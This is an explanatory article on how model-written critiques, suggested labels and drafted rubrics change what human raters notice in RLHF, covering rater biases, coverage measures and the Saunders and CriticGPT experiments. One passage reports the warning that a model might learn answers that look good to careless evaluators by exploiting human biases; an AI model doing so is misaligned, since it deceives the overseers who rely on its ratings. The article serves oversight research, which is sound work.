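# How model-drafted critiques and rubrics change what human raters notice

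## What are model-drafted critiques and rubrics, and how do raters use them?

Companies that build AI models pay raters (called annotators, labellers or reviewers in some settings) to judge the quality of model outputs, such as answers, summaries and code. Some raters now start from a critique or a rubric drafted by another model. A critique is a written statement that points out one or more specific flaws in an output, and a model that writes critiques is called a critic. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring the output. Programmers who review code, radiologists who read scans and scientists who referee papers get similar help.

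### How human judgements train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. Developers then train the first model to write answers that score well. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its open models of that name, gives the whole sequence in a few lines. Its reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns choices between pairs into scores. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

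$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Raters can also comment on single answers, a kind of feedback that *Gemini* (2023) lists alongside comparisons.

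If raters never notice a flaw, they choose answers with it as often as answers without it, so nothing in training discourages it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a model might even learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

### Why raters miss flaws

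Better models make the rater's job harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT grew more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler, and calls this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF". Long outputs are also harder to check. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared pairs of research reports and gave the main reason for each choice. One sample reason in their guidelines is that a report contradicts itself on the timeline, which an annotator can notice only by remembering dates from one part of the report to another. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which reviewed transcripts of people talking to chatbots, concludes that thorough human review of even one transcript "is often feasible only with AI assistance".

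Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. Saunders and colleagues say that most of these methods assume judging the help is easier than doing the original task. For example, a programmer who would never have noticed a bug on line 40 can often confirm it within a minute once somebody points it out. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) describes the aim as having a rater and an AI judge better together than either does alone. Her group built an assistant that searches for evidence on factual claims and writes the rater a report.

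But the assumption covers only the flaws that the critic points out. A programmer who confirms the bug on line 40 learns nothing about line 200, and whether she still reads line 200 carefully depends on how people respond to critiques.

### Five forms of help

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council has closed a swimming pool, and a model's summary of the article has three flaws. It gives the repair bill as £2 million instead of £1.2 million, leaves out an engineer's warning about the roof, and credits the mayor with a remark made by one of her opponents. If a critic compares the summary with the article and finds only the first two flaws, those are listed flaws and the misattributed remark is an unlisted flaw.

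A prefilled critique suits a rater whose task is to write down every flaw. She clicks a button to copy the critic's sentence about the repair bill into her answer box, where she can edit it. Saunders and colleagues built a page like this. Their model wrote eight critiques of each summary, and the page removed duplicates and ranked the rest by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. None of the prefilled critiques covers the misattributed remark, so the rater has to notice it and write that critique herself.

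Raters can also see the critic's comments while doing another task, such as scoring the summary out of seven or choosing between two summaries. In an example from OpenAI's CriticGPT, the display highlights a line of code meant to keep a program inside one folder, and the comment beside it explains how an attacker could get round the check with a similarly named directory. Designers have many ways to present this help. Bridgers mentions showing or hiding the assistant's verdict, giving all the search results or only the cited ones, and setting out the reasoning for opposing verdicts, and she adds that some presentations may be more leading than others. In the pool example, the rater lowers her score because of the bill and the warning, but someone who later sees the score can't tell which flaws she counted.

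A suggested label goes further, because the model fills in the judgement itself. The rater sees "accuracy: 3 out of 5" and "incomplete: yes" already entered. *RoboJudge* (2026), a study of models that judge AI-generated videos for robotics, used this arrangement for its training data. Three models proposed scores and checklist labels, and the researchers averaged the scores. Human annotators then corrected missed or overstated violations and wrote short notes on the visual evidence. If the pool summary came with "misattribution: no", the rater would have to change the label to record the flaw, but could accept it without doing anything.

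With a drafted rubric, the model chooses the criteria for judging an output, and the rater (or another model) applies them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) represents the rubric for a prompt $x$ as a set of criteria, $\mathcal{R}(x) = \{c_1, \ldots, c_K\}$, each covering a quality such as correctness or clarity. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafted 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Those rubrics served directly as the training reward.

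A rubric that omits a criterion can give full marks to a faulty response. Suppose the model drafts three criteria for the pool summary: the right repair bill (weight 3), the engineer's warning (weight 2) and a length under 150 words (weight 1). The faulty summary runs to 120 words and scores 1 out of 6. Correcting the bill and briefly adding the warning raises the score to 6 out of 6, even though the summary still attributes to the mayor something her opponent said. Developers know that first drafts leave things out. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that drafts several rubrics, keeps the one that best tells responses apart, adds criteria for requirements and flaws that the draft overlooked, and removes shallow criteria.

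Finally, the page can hide the critique until the rater has answered. She reads the article and the summary alone and lists, say, the wrong bill and the misattributed remark. Then the critic's comments appear, and she adds the missing warning to her list. This takes longer than the other arrangements, but if the page stores both answers, the first one shows what she found by herself.

### Four biases

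Psychologists and radiologists have names for several ways in which such help can bend a judgement.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to shift later judgements toward it. A rater who sees a suggested score of 3 out of 5 tends to give a score closer to 3 than she would have without the suggestion.

Priming means that something a person has just seen makes related things come to mind more easily. A critique about a wrong figure may lead the rater to look for other wrong figures. That helps the rater find any that exist, but not errors of another kind, such as a misattributed remark.

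Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, either by accepting its errors or by not looking for problems it doesn't flag. According to Bridgers, what she calls over-trust would show up in rating data as higher accuracy overall with the assistant's help, but lower accuracy than raters would have reached alone where the assistant is wrong.

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to stop looking after finding one problem. The term comes from radiology, where a reader who has spotted one abnormality on a scan may miss a second. If a critic model lists two flaws at the start, the rater might not search for others at all.

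### How much AI help raters get now

In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its own labelling pipeline, but it is hard to tell from outside what came of the plan. A job advertisement for its human-data team mentions data campaigns with outside vendors and AI trainers, and also "scalable synthetic data generation", but not how the two are connected. Google has disclosed only a little more. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "leveraging the model itself to assist in these processes" as a key focus in improving data for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. That could equally mean a critic whose comments appear on the rater's screen or an automatic filter that raters never see.

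In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and criticised recent releases for not disclosing how their developers collect human feedback. Readers can't tell from such documents what share of ratings at the largest laboratories starts from a model's draft.

Skywork AI publishes open reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it had models describe each pair of answers by the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and the qualities a user would want. The models also drafted a guideline for judging that particular pair. Fewer than twenty trained annotators then judged the pairs, taking between ten seconds and five minutes on each. They could edit the model-written material and consult search engines and AI assistants. To save time on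 objective questions, a model had often already marked each answer correct or incorrect. The protocol forbids annotators from relying fully on models, leaves the final judgement to them, and counts the whole process as "human annotation". A data set described this way can therefore contain labels suggested by models and criteria drafted by them.

Liu and colleagues also report a comparison that seems to favour AI help. On objective pairs, people without AI tools agreed with the project's reference labels 81% of the time, against 87% for a combination of model and human curation. But the reference labels came from annotators whose protocol allowed AI help. Unaided people may have agreed less often because they made more mistakes, or because AI help moved the reference labels towards the models' view, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the percentages alone.

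Other projects forbid AI help outright. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a data set from the chip company Nvidia, more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared answers and were not allowed to use language models. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, based on internal documents and interviews, that contractors on OpenAI projects work under a similar ban. One document bars people who review other contractors' work from using AI even for grammar or translation. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, confirmed that its contracts prohibit language models. Some contractors still use them, and one told Cox that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught".

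The ban applies to tools that workers bring themselves, so the company can still show raters a model's critique on the task page. It can then log what each rater saw and compare her ratings with those of a colleague who saw no critique. If a contractor quietly pastes the task into a chatbot, the rating enters the data as unaided human judgement.

In some research projects, the human role has shifted further. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, the researchers first read transcripts themselves, guided by a model's labels. They then acted as supervisors of two AI annotators, which tagged the conversations for 63 kinds of signal.

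### What a list can add and take away

This kind of help can work. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who saw model critiques wrote about 50% more critiques, counting both their own and the model's. But a higher count can hide a loss. If three raters read the pool summary without help, one might find the wrong bill and the misattributed remark, another the missing warning, and the third only the misattributed remark. That makes four finds, which together cover every flaw. If all three instead get the critic's list, which includes the bill and the warning but not the remark, each might confirm those two flaws and move on to the next task. The total would rise to six finds and no rater would report fewer flaws than before, but nobody would notice the misattributed remark.

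A model-drafted list can help a rater notice flaws they would have missed, but it can also lead them to overlook others they would have found on their own. The question is how often each happens and with which forms of help.

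## How can one tell whether help has narrowed what raters notice?

The loss was easy to see in the swimming-pool summary because we knew all three flaws in advance. A research team with a few thousand ratings has only what the raters wrote down. A higher count of flaws per rater can hide a loss, so the team also needs a few other measures and a comparison group of raters who worked without help.

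### What to measure

A rater's detection rate is the share of an output's real flaws that she reports. When raters see a critique, researchers need separate rates for the flaws it lists and the flaws it leaves out. The rate on listed flaws mostly reflects how readily raters accept the critique's points, so only the rate on unlisted flaws shows how well they search for themselves.

Panel coverage is the number of distinct real flaws that at least one rater in a group finds. If $k$ raters work independently and each has probability $p_j$ of finding flaw $j$, the chance that all of them miss it is $(1-p_j)^k$. The expected coverage is therefore

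$$C_k = \sum_j \left[1 - (1 - p_j)^k\right]$$

Overlap is the extent to which two raters find the same flaws, and there are at least two common ways to calculate it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study of scientific peer review, divides the number of problems that two reviews share by the number in the shorter list. Jaccard similarity divides the number of flaws both raters found by the total number of different flaws they found. Suppose one rater finds four flaws, and another finds the same four plus four more. Their overlap is 100% by Gusev's formula and 50% by Jaccard's, so it makes little sense to compare percentages across papers without checking the formula.

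People working without help find surprisingly few of the same problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same videotaped tests of a computer system. Together the evaluators found 93 problems, but all four found only 20% of these, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven such studies, found the same pattern among novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

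Overlap between the flaws raters report is informative only alongside coverage, because low overlap isn't good in itself. Two excellent raters who find every flaw will agree completely, and two careless raters who each report one flaw at random will hardly ever agree.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports both the share of errors found and the overlap between reviews, with models as the reviewers. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The Jaccard overlap was also lower across the two models (41.2%) than between two reviews by the original one (52.2%). Two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so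 the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from the variety.

Finally, one can compare the mix of flaws by type and severity, which totals don't show. Two panels can each cover ten flaws even if one finds mostly wrong figures and the other mostly omissions.

All these quantities depend on deciding when two comments describe the same flaw. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked clinical notes drafted by commercial AI products and ended up with 618 verified findings. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, there were about 265 distinct errors. Grouping them by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529. Gusev had four models extract and match the reviewers' criticisms, and the average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% across the models, but every comparison he made went in the same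 direction with all four. A difference between two groups of raters is therefore easier to trust than either group's figure on its own, as long as the same matching rule applies to both.

### Twenty flaws and three raters

Suppose an output has 20 flaws, and a rater working alone has a 0.3 chance of finding any one of them. On average, she finds 6, and three such raters find $20 \times (1 - 0.7^3) \approx 13.1$ different flaws between them.

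Now a critic lists 8 of the 20 flaws, and raters accept each listed flaw with probability 0.9. If they also search less carefully, so that their detection rate on the other 12 falls from 0.3 to 0.1, each rater reports

$$8 \times 0.9 + 12 \times 0.1 = 8.4$$

flaws. That is 40% more than before. But three raters together now cover

$$8 \times (1 - 0.1^3) + 12 \times (1 - 0.9^3) \approx 8.0 + 3.2 = 11.2$$

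which is about two fewer than the unassisted panel. The list adds 2.7 flaws to the panel's coverage of the listed eight and costs it 4.6 of the other twelve.

The result depends heavily on the size of the panel:

| Raters | Flaws covered without the list | Flaws covered with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 15.8 |

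A single rater does better with the list, two raters do equally well with or without it, and panels of three or more do worse with it. One or two raters will already have accepted the listed flaws, so extra raters add almost nothing on those, and they rarely find unlisted flaws. An experiment with one rater per output would therefore show a clear benefit from a critique that hurts a panel of five.

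The list could also help the panel. If raters still detected unlisted flaws at the earlier rate of 0.3, three of them would cover 15.9 flaws. The list does net harm to a three-person panel only if that rate falls below about 0.17, a drop of more than two-fifths. For ten raters, the threshold is about 0.26, so a much smaller drop does net harm.

Gusev's counts from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, follow a similar pattern. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the average number of criticisms per review rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3, while the number of distinct criticisms in a set of three reviews fell from 19.9 to 19.0. The counts alone can't establish whether AI help caused the drop, but someone looking only at individual reviews would have missed the drop.

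Weighting flaws by severity can change the conclusion about whether the list helps. Suppose 4 of the 20 flaws are severe and count three times as much as the rest, for a total of 28 points. Without the list, three raters find 18.4 points' worth of flaws on average, regardless of which flaws are severe. With the list, they average 19.2 points if it includes all four severe flaws, but only 13.4 if it includes none. A critic that mostly lists typos probably isn't worth using, but one that reliably catches severe flaws might be, even if the panel finds fewer flaws overall.

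The example overstates how well unassisted panels perform. It assumes that every flaw is equally hard for people to find, but real raters tend to miss the same difficult ones, so adding people helps less than it does in the table.

### Substitution and suppression

Raters who receive a list of critiques usually write fewer of their own, for two possible reasons. They may take from the list flaws they would have found anyway (substitution), or they may miss unlisted flaws they would have found without the list (suppression).

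In the example, a rater working alone finds 6 flaws. On average, 2.4 of these are among the eight that the critic lists and 3.6 are among the other twelve. When she gets the list, she no longer has to write up the 2.4 herself. A drop from 6 critiques to 3.6 would be pure substitution, with none of the flaws she finds alone lost. But her detection rate on the unlisted flaws has fallen to 0.1, so she writes only 1.2 critiques. The further drop of 2.4 is suppression. Someone who saw only the fall from 6 to 1.2 could not tell that half of it was harmless.

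The total number of flaws a rater reports doesn't show whether help has narrowed what she notices either. If she stopped searching and only worked through the list, she would still report 7.2 flaws, more than she finds alone.

To separate the two, researchers have to compare how often assisted and unassisted raters detect flaws the critique didn't list. They must run the critic on every output, including those that some raters will judge without seeing the critique, so they know which of the unassisted raters' finds to compare. They also need to assign help at random, because careful raters might be more or less willing to ask for it.

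Comparing listed with unlisted flaws within the assisted group can't replace a control group of unassisted raters, because model critics may well list the flaws that people also find easy. Suppose a critique lists 8 of 20 flaws, and unassisted raters find 45% of those 8 and 20% of the other 12, for an average of 6 flaws per rater, or 30%. If assisted raters find 90% of the listed flaws and 20% of the unlisted ones, they find unlisted flaws as often as unassisted raters do, even though 20% is lower than their 90% on listed flaws and the unassisted group's 30% average.

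Psychologists have made a subtler version of this mistake when studying whether finding one target, B, in a visual search makes people more likely to miss another, A. The usual method took the trials on which people found B first, calculated how often they then found A, and compared this with how often people find A when it appears alone. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this comparison can show an effect where none exists. In their example, people find A 65% of the time and B 90% of the time, and neither affects the other. They find both on 58.5% of trials, and B comes first on four-fifths of those, or 46.8% of all trials. On another 31.5% they find only B. The usual calculation gives 46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5), or about 60%. This is five points too low because it leaves out the trials on which people found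 A first, which tend to be the ones where A was easy to spot.

When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. In another group's published data, it shrank but remained significant. The same error could easily occur in a study of critiques. A researcher who examined only the cases in which raters accepted a listed flaw before reporting an unlisted one would exclude the unlisted flaws that raters noticed immediately, and would find suppression even if there was none. Counting every output in randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

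### How a shared list makes a search look complete

We set the number of flaws in the example at 20, but the number in a real output is usually unknown. Software engineers have a method for estimating it, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals.

To estimate the number of deer in a forest, a biologist catches some, marks them, lets them go and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the population. With raters, the flaws that one person finds play the part of the marked deer. If she finds $n_1$ flaws, her colleague finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

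$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces how capture-recapture reached software. In 1972 Mills proposed seeding a program with artificial defects and seeing what share of them a tester caught. A year later, Basin replaced the artificial defects with ones another tester had found. In the early 1990s a group at Bell Labs applied the method to inspections, in which several engineers read a design separately before meeting to discuss it. The estimated number of defects helps a team decide whether to inspect the design again, which matters because inspections find only 57% of defects on average, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

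Two unassisted raters from the example find 6 flaws each and have $20 \times 0.3^2 = 1.8$ in common on average. The estimate is therefore $6 \times 6 / 1.8 = 20$, the true number of flaws.

Two assisted raters each find 8.4 flaws. They have $8 \times 0.9^2 + 12 \times 0.1^2 = 6.6$ in common, so the estimated total is $8.4 \times 8.4 / 6.6 \approx 10.7$. Each pair has actually found 10.2 flaws and missed 9.8. The unassisted pair would correctly conclude that they were about halfway through, but the assisted pair would conclude that they had found 95% of the flaws, with perhaps half a flaw left.

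The formula goes wrong because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that raters search independently. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common. The same can happen to raters who share a critique but never speak to each other, because the critique makes the same eight flaws easy for both to find and leaves the same twelve hard.

Better estimators only partly fix this. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For three raters, its simplest version is the panel's coverage plus two-thirds of the number of flaws that exactly one rater found. This gives an estimate of 19.0 for three unassisted raters and 13.3 for three assisted raters. A statistical correction can do little about flaws that nobody looks for, because they barely show up in the data.

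Even without AI help, the method works poorly with small groups. Briand and colleagues tested it on requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects, each of which six to eight software professionals at NASA had read alone. They afterwards grouped these readers into teams of two to six and compared the estimates with the true totals. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four readers no estimator was accurate enough to be useful. With three readers, the jackknife estimate was typically 27% too low.

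In the 20-flaw example, about 15% of unassisted pairs would by chance find no flaws in common, and the basic formula would then require dividing by zero. Chapman's version, which El-Emam and Laitenberger found worked best for two inspectors, adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end, so it always gives an answer.

To get an accurate estimate, a team should therefore keep some raters from seeing the critique. It could also treat the critic as one of the two searchers. If the critic lists 8 flaws, an unassisted rater finds 6, and on average 2.4 of these are the same, the estimate is again 20 flaws in total. But if the same flaws are easy for the critic and the rater to find, as in the case where people find listed flaws at a rate of 0.45, the overlap rises to 3.6 and the estimate drops to 13.3.

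### Which flaws can researchers count?

To calculate detection rates, researchers need a list of known flaws. They can plant the flaws themselves, collect flaws that occurred naturally, or have experts annotate a set of outputs, but each method misses different flaws.

Seeded flaws are well suited to studying suppression because experimenters know where every flaw is and can randomly choose which ones the critique mentions, so that listed and unlisted flaws are equally hard to find on average. OpenAI seeded bugs in code when it tested CriticGPT. The usual objection, which Briand and colleagues credit to Musa and others, is that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones. A seeded set also contains only the types of mistake its designers thought of. Random lists differ from real critiques too, because the flaws a real critic misses may be the same ones people find hard. For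 their NASA test, Briand and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using documents seeded with defects that had come up during the original projects.

Natural flaws are more realistic than inserted ones, but someone has to find them before they can be counted. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, had human researchers examine 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged, and they confirmed 263. That result measures the checker's precision, but not how many mistakes it missed. To estimate that, the team inserted 90 errors of its own, and the checker caught 60% of them.

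A common alternative is to pool the flaws that reviewers found and treat the pool as complete. For one scientific paper in *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, the pool held 28 valid flaws. Four human reviewers found 14 and a model found the other 14, with almost no overlap, so a list built from either source alone would have missed about half. Even the pooled list omits any flaw that nobody raised. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), which compared how well people and models picked out relevant studies for a literature review, had the same limit. Its reference set could not include a relevant study that every workflow had missed.

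Pooling is especially risky when the raters had help. In the 20-flaw example, three assisted raters produce a pool of 11.2 flaws, so each appears to have found 75% of the flaws when the true figure is 42%. Any flaw that the list caused all three to miss is absent from the key, so scoring against the key can't reveal that the list suppressed it.

The standard for confirming an error also affects whether a rater appears correct. Fox and colleagues had one model propose possible errors in the clinical notes, then had that same model and one from another company try to refute them. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict standard left out some real errors. A physician reviewed nine rejected candidates that the models had rated important and judged all nine to be genuine failures. A rater who reported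 one of those nine would appear mistaken under the strict standard.

Expert-annotated datasets are meant to settle such questions in advance. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five of them for research on scalable oversight. Each contains questions with long written solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts' notes on the flaws.

| Data set | Subject | Source of the flawed material | What a critic must identify |
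|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Models' own mistakes | The error an expert described |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Flawed solutions by experts | The first error |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Flawed solutions by models | The first error |
| Python650 | Code | Models' arguments about whether a program works | What is wrong with the argument |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | Solutions by models | The error in each flawed sentence |

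Recchia and colleagues used these sets to test models, but their human baselines show why it matters to ask raters for the specific flaw. For one part of the code set, they selected arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, and experts correctly explained what was wrong with only 26% of them. If a key records just "correct" or "flawed", a rater who rejects an output for an imaginary problem gets the same credit as one who found the real one.

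An answer key that records only the first error cannot reveal satisfaction of search, because a rater who finds that error and stops reading gets full marks. This limits both the first-error sets in FindTheFlaws and ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical test cases from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Recording only the first error makes sense in mathematics, where later steps often inherit it.

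CELS is the most useful of the five for measuring breadth, because experts judged every sentence. But sentences that only one reviewer objected to are labeled "ambiguous" and left out of the tests. In the surgery portion, Recchia and colleagues count 479 ambiguous sentences and 598 flawed ones. Some of those lone objections are surely mistakes, but others must be real flaws that only one expert noticed, and those are the flaws a panel is most likely to miss when everyone starts from the same list.

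## Do model-written critiques help raters find more flaws in AI outputs?

Raters who see a model's critiques usually report more flaws than raters who work alone. OpenAI found this with summaries in 2022 and with code in 2024. There is much less evidence that critiques help raters choose the better of two answers, the judgement usually used to train reward models. OpenAI did not report how often raters in either experiment found the flaws that the critic had left out, so we can't tell from these results whether seeing critiques made raters miss more of them.

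### An experiment with summaries

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers read passages of up to roughly 3,000 words and criticised short summaries, each covering one topic from a passage. Every topic had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that the labeller tried to make hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each topic, two per summary, and one of each pair saw up to eight critiques written by the model while the other saw none. They had no time limit.

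The 50% rise in critiques appeared with all three kinds of summary, and labellers with help took about as long as those without. Labellers with help were also harsher. On the model's own summaries, labellers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those shown critiques found something 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. The lower rating may be more accurate, or labellers may have scored lower simply because they had just read a list of criticisms.

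The deliberately flawed summaries are a better test, because their writers had recorded what was wrong with them. Labellers with critiques found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers also judged the other labellers' critiques, and accepted 71% from the assisted group and 73% from the unassisted group as valid. Assisted labellers submitted more critiques in total, so these figures imply that most of the extra critiques were valid, but that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

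Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, and the largest increase was in the number of omissions found. Labellers also found more inaccuracies and a larger number of severe flaws, but these increases were smaller. In the swimming-pool example, this kind of help would be more likely to lead a labeller to notice that the engineer's warning is missing than that the remark is misattributed.

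Eight critiques could also cover far fewer than eight flaws. The random samples that Saunders and colleagues published include a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights. Five critiques of it remained after duplicates were removed, and all five were about the spelling of "principals".

### What labellers stopped writing

Most of the critiques that assisted labellers submitted came from the model. Saunders and colleagues describe the number taken from the model as comparable to the number that unassisted labellers wrote. For every 100 critiques from the unassisted group, the assisted group submitted about 150, of which about 100 came from the model and 50 were the labellers' own. Assisted labellers therefore wrote roughly half as many critiques themselves as unassisted labellers did. This is only an estimate, since the drop would be 40% if 90 came from the model and 60% if 110 did.

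Substitution alone could explain a fall of that size. If half of the critiques labellers write unaided also appear on the model's list, labellers can click on those instead of typing them and still find everything else. An overlap that large is plausible, because the model learned to write critiques by imitating the same pool of labellers. Saunders and colleagues say the model was unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written. They also told labellers to take enough time to find every possible critique in at least 90% of cases, which should have discouraged them from stopping at the end of the list.

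But if the overlap were only a fifth, labellers who kept searching as before would have written about 80 critiques of their own, and the remaining drop of 30 would be due to suppression. OpenAI released both the critiques that labellers saw and the ones they wrote, so someone could estimate the overlap by comparing each unassisted labeller's critiques with those shown to assisted labellers for the same summary.

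One published result is evidence against a large drop in the number of additional flaws labellers find when they have model critiques. On deliberately flawed summaries, assisted labellers gave 0.24 valid critiques per summary beyond the seeded flaw (standard error 0.06), and unassisted labellers gave 0.18 (standard error 0.05). If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to +0.21, so assistance could have anywhere from halved these extra critiques to doubled them. The count also includes critiques copied from the model, so labellers could have found fewer flaws the model hadn't listed even if the total rose.

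Each summary had only one assisted labeller, so the design also can't show whether several people given the same list would find the same flaws.

### CriticGPT

The next experiment used a much stronger critic on a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT.

To get code with known flaws, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors explained each bug in writing, as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own explanation. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons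 and used it to train the critic.

A contractor who compares two critiques of ordinary code may not notice an important bug that both of them miss. The seeded bugs solved this problem because the contractor who inserted a bug could check whether each critique mentioned it.

Training alone made the critic cautious. It made few false claims but also left out real problems. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that makes critiques longer:

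1. Force the critic to quote a passage from the code, so that it has to comment on it, and generate four versions.
2. Keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. Make the critic quote another passage in each of these, and repeat until there have been four rounds and 28 critiques.
4. Choose the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

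A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. Across the four settings McAleese and colleagues tested, CriticGPT quoted an average of two to five passages. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs, and the researchers say they don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

To test CriticGPT with people, the researchers filled the answer box with its comments before a contractor began. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

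Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. These teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The contractors apparently contributed mainly by removing bad comments. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false claims than any version of the critic. Compared with critiques by unaided contractors, raters preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time and CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

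The teams' lack of improvement over the critic alone doesn't show that contractors stopped looking for bugs themselves. Suppose the critic catches 80% of bugs and a contractor working alone catches 30%, and the contractor is equally likely to catch a bug whether or not the critic does. The team would catch 86% if the contractor searched as carefully as before, and 80% if the contractor only checked the critic's list, or less if they deleted some correct comments. Differences that small are hard to see in ratings on a seven-point scale.

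McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

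The comparison probably overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers for which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. The 24% would amount to 12% of all answers if the critic had reported problems in half of them, and to 6%, the same as the other rate, if it had reported problems in a quarter. The result still shows that raters had passed many answers with problems that other people recognised once a critic pointed them out.

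### Can a comprehensiveness score register flaws that nobody noticed?

The evidence that CriticGPT made people's reviews more complete comes from other people's opinions of those reviews. Contractors looked at four critiques of the same code and answered the question "Are there any clear and severe problems that the critique missed?" on a scale from 1 (missing problems) to 7 (all problems mentioned).

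A rater can mark a critique down for missing a problem only if they know about the problem. They might learn of it from the on-screen description of the known bug, from one of the other three critiques, or from reading the code themselves. For example, a program might mishandle passwords, time zones and open files. The description gives the password bug, the team's critique adds the time-zone bug, and no critique mentions the files. The team's critique gets a 7 unless the rater notices the third bug.

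The score can reflect some suppression. If an unaided reviewer's critique appears beside the team's and mentions the open files, the rater can see that the team missed them. But suppose that people find this bug 30% of the time without the list and never with it. If the score relies on one unaided reviewer, that reviewer also misses the bug in 70% of comparisons, and the rater sees no sign of the loss.

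The choice of code makes this problem worse. To compare teams with unaided people, McAleese and colleagues used programs in which a ChatGPT rater had already found a clear bug. These bugs are easier for people to find than the inserted ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about the flaws people tend to overlook.

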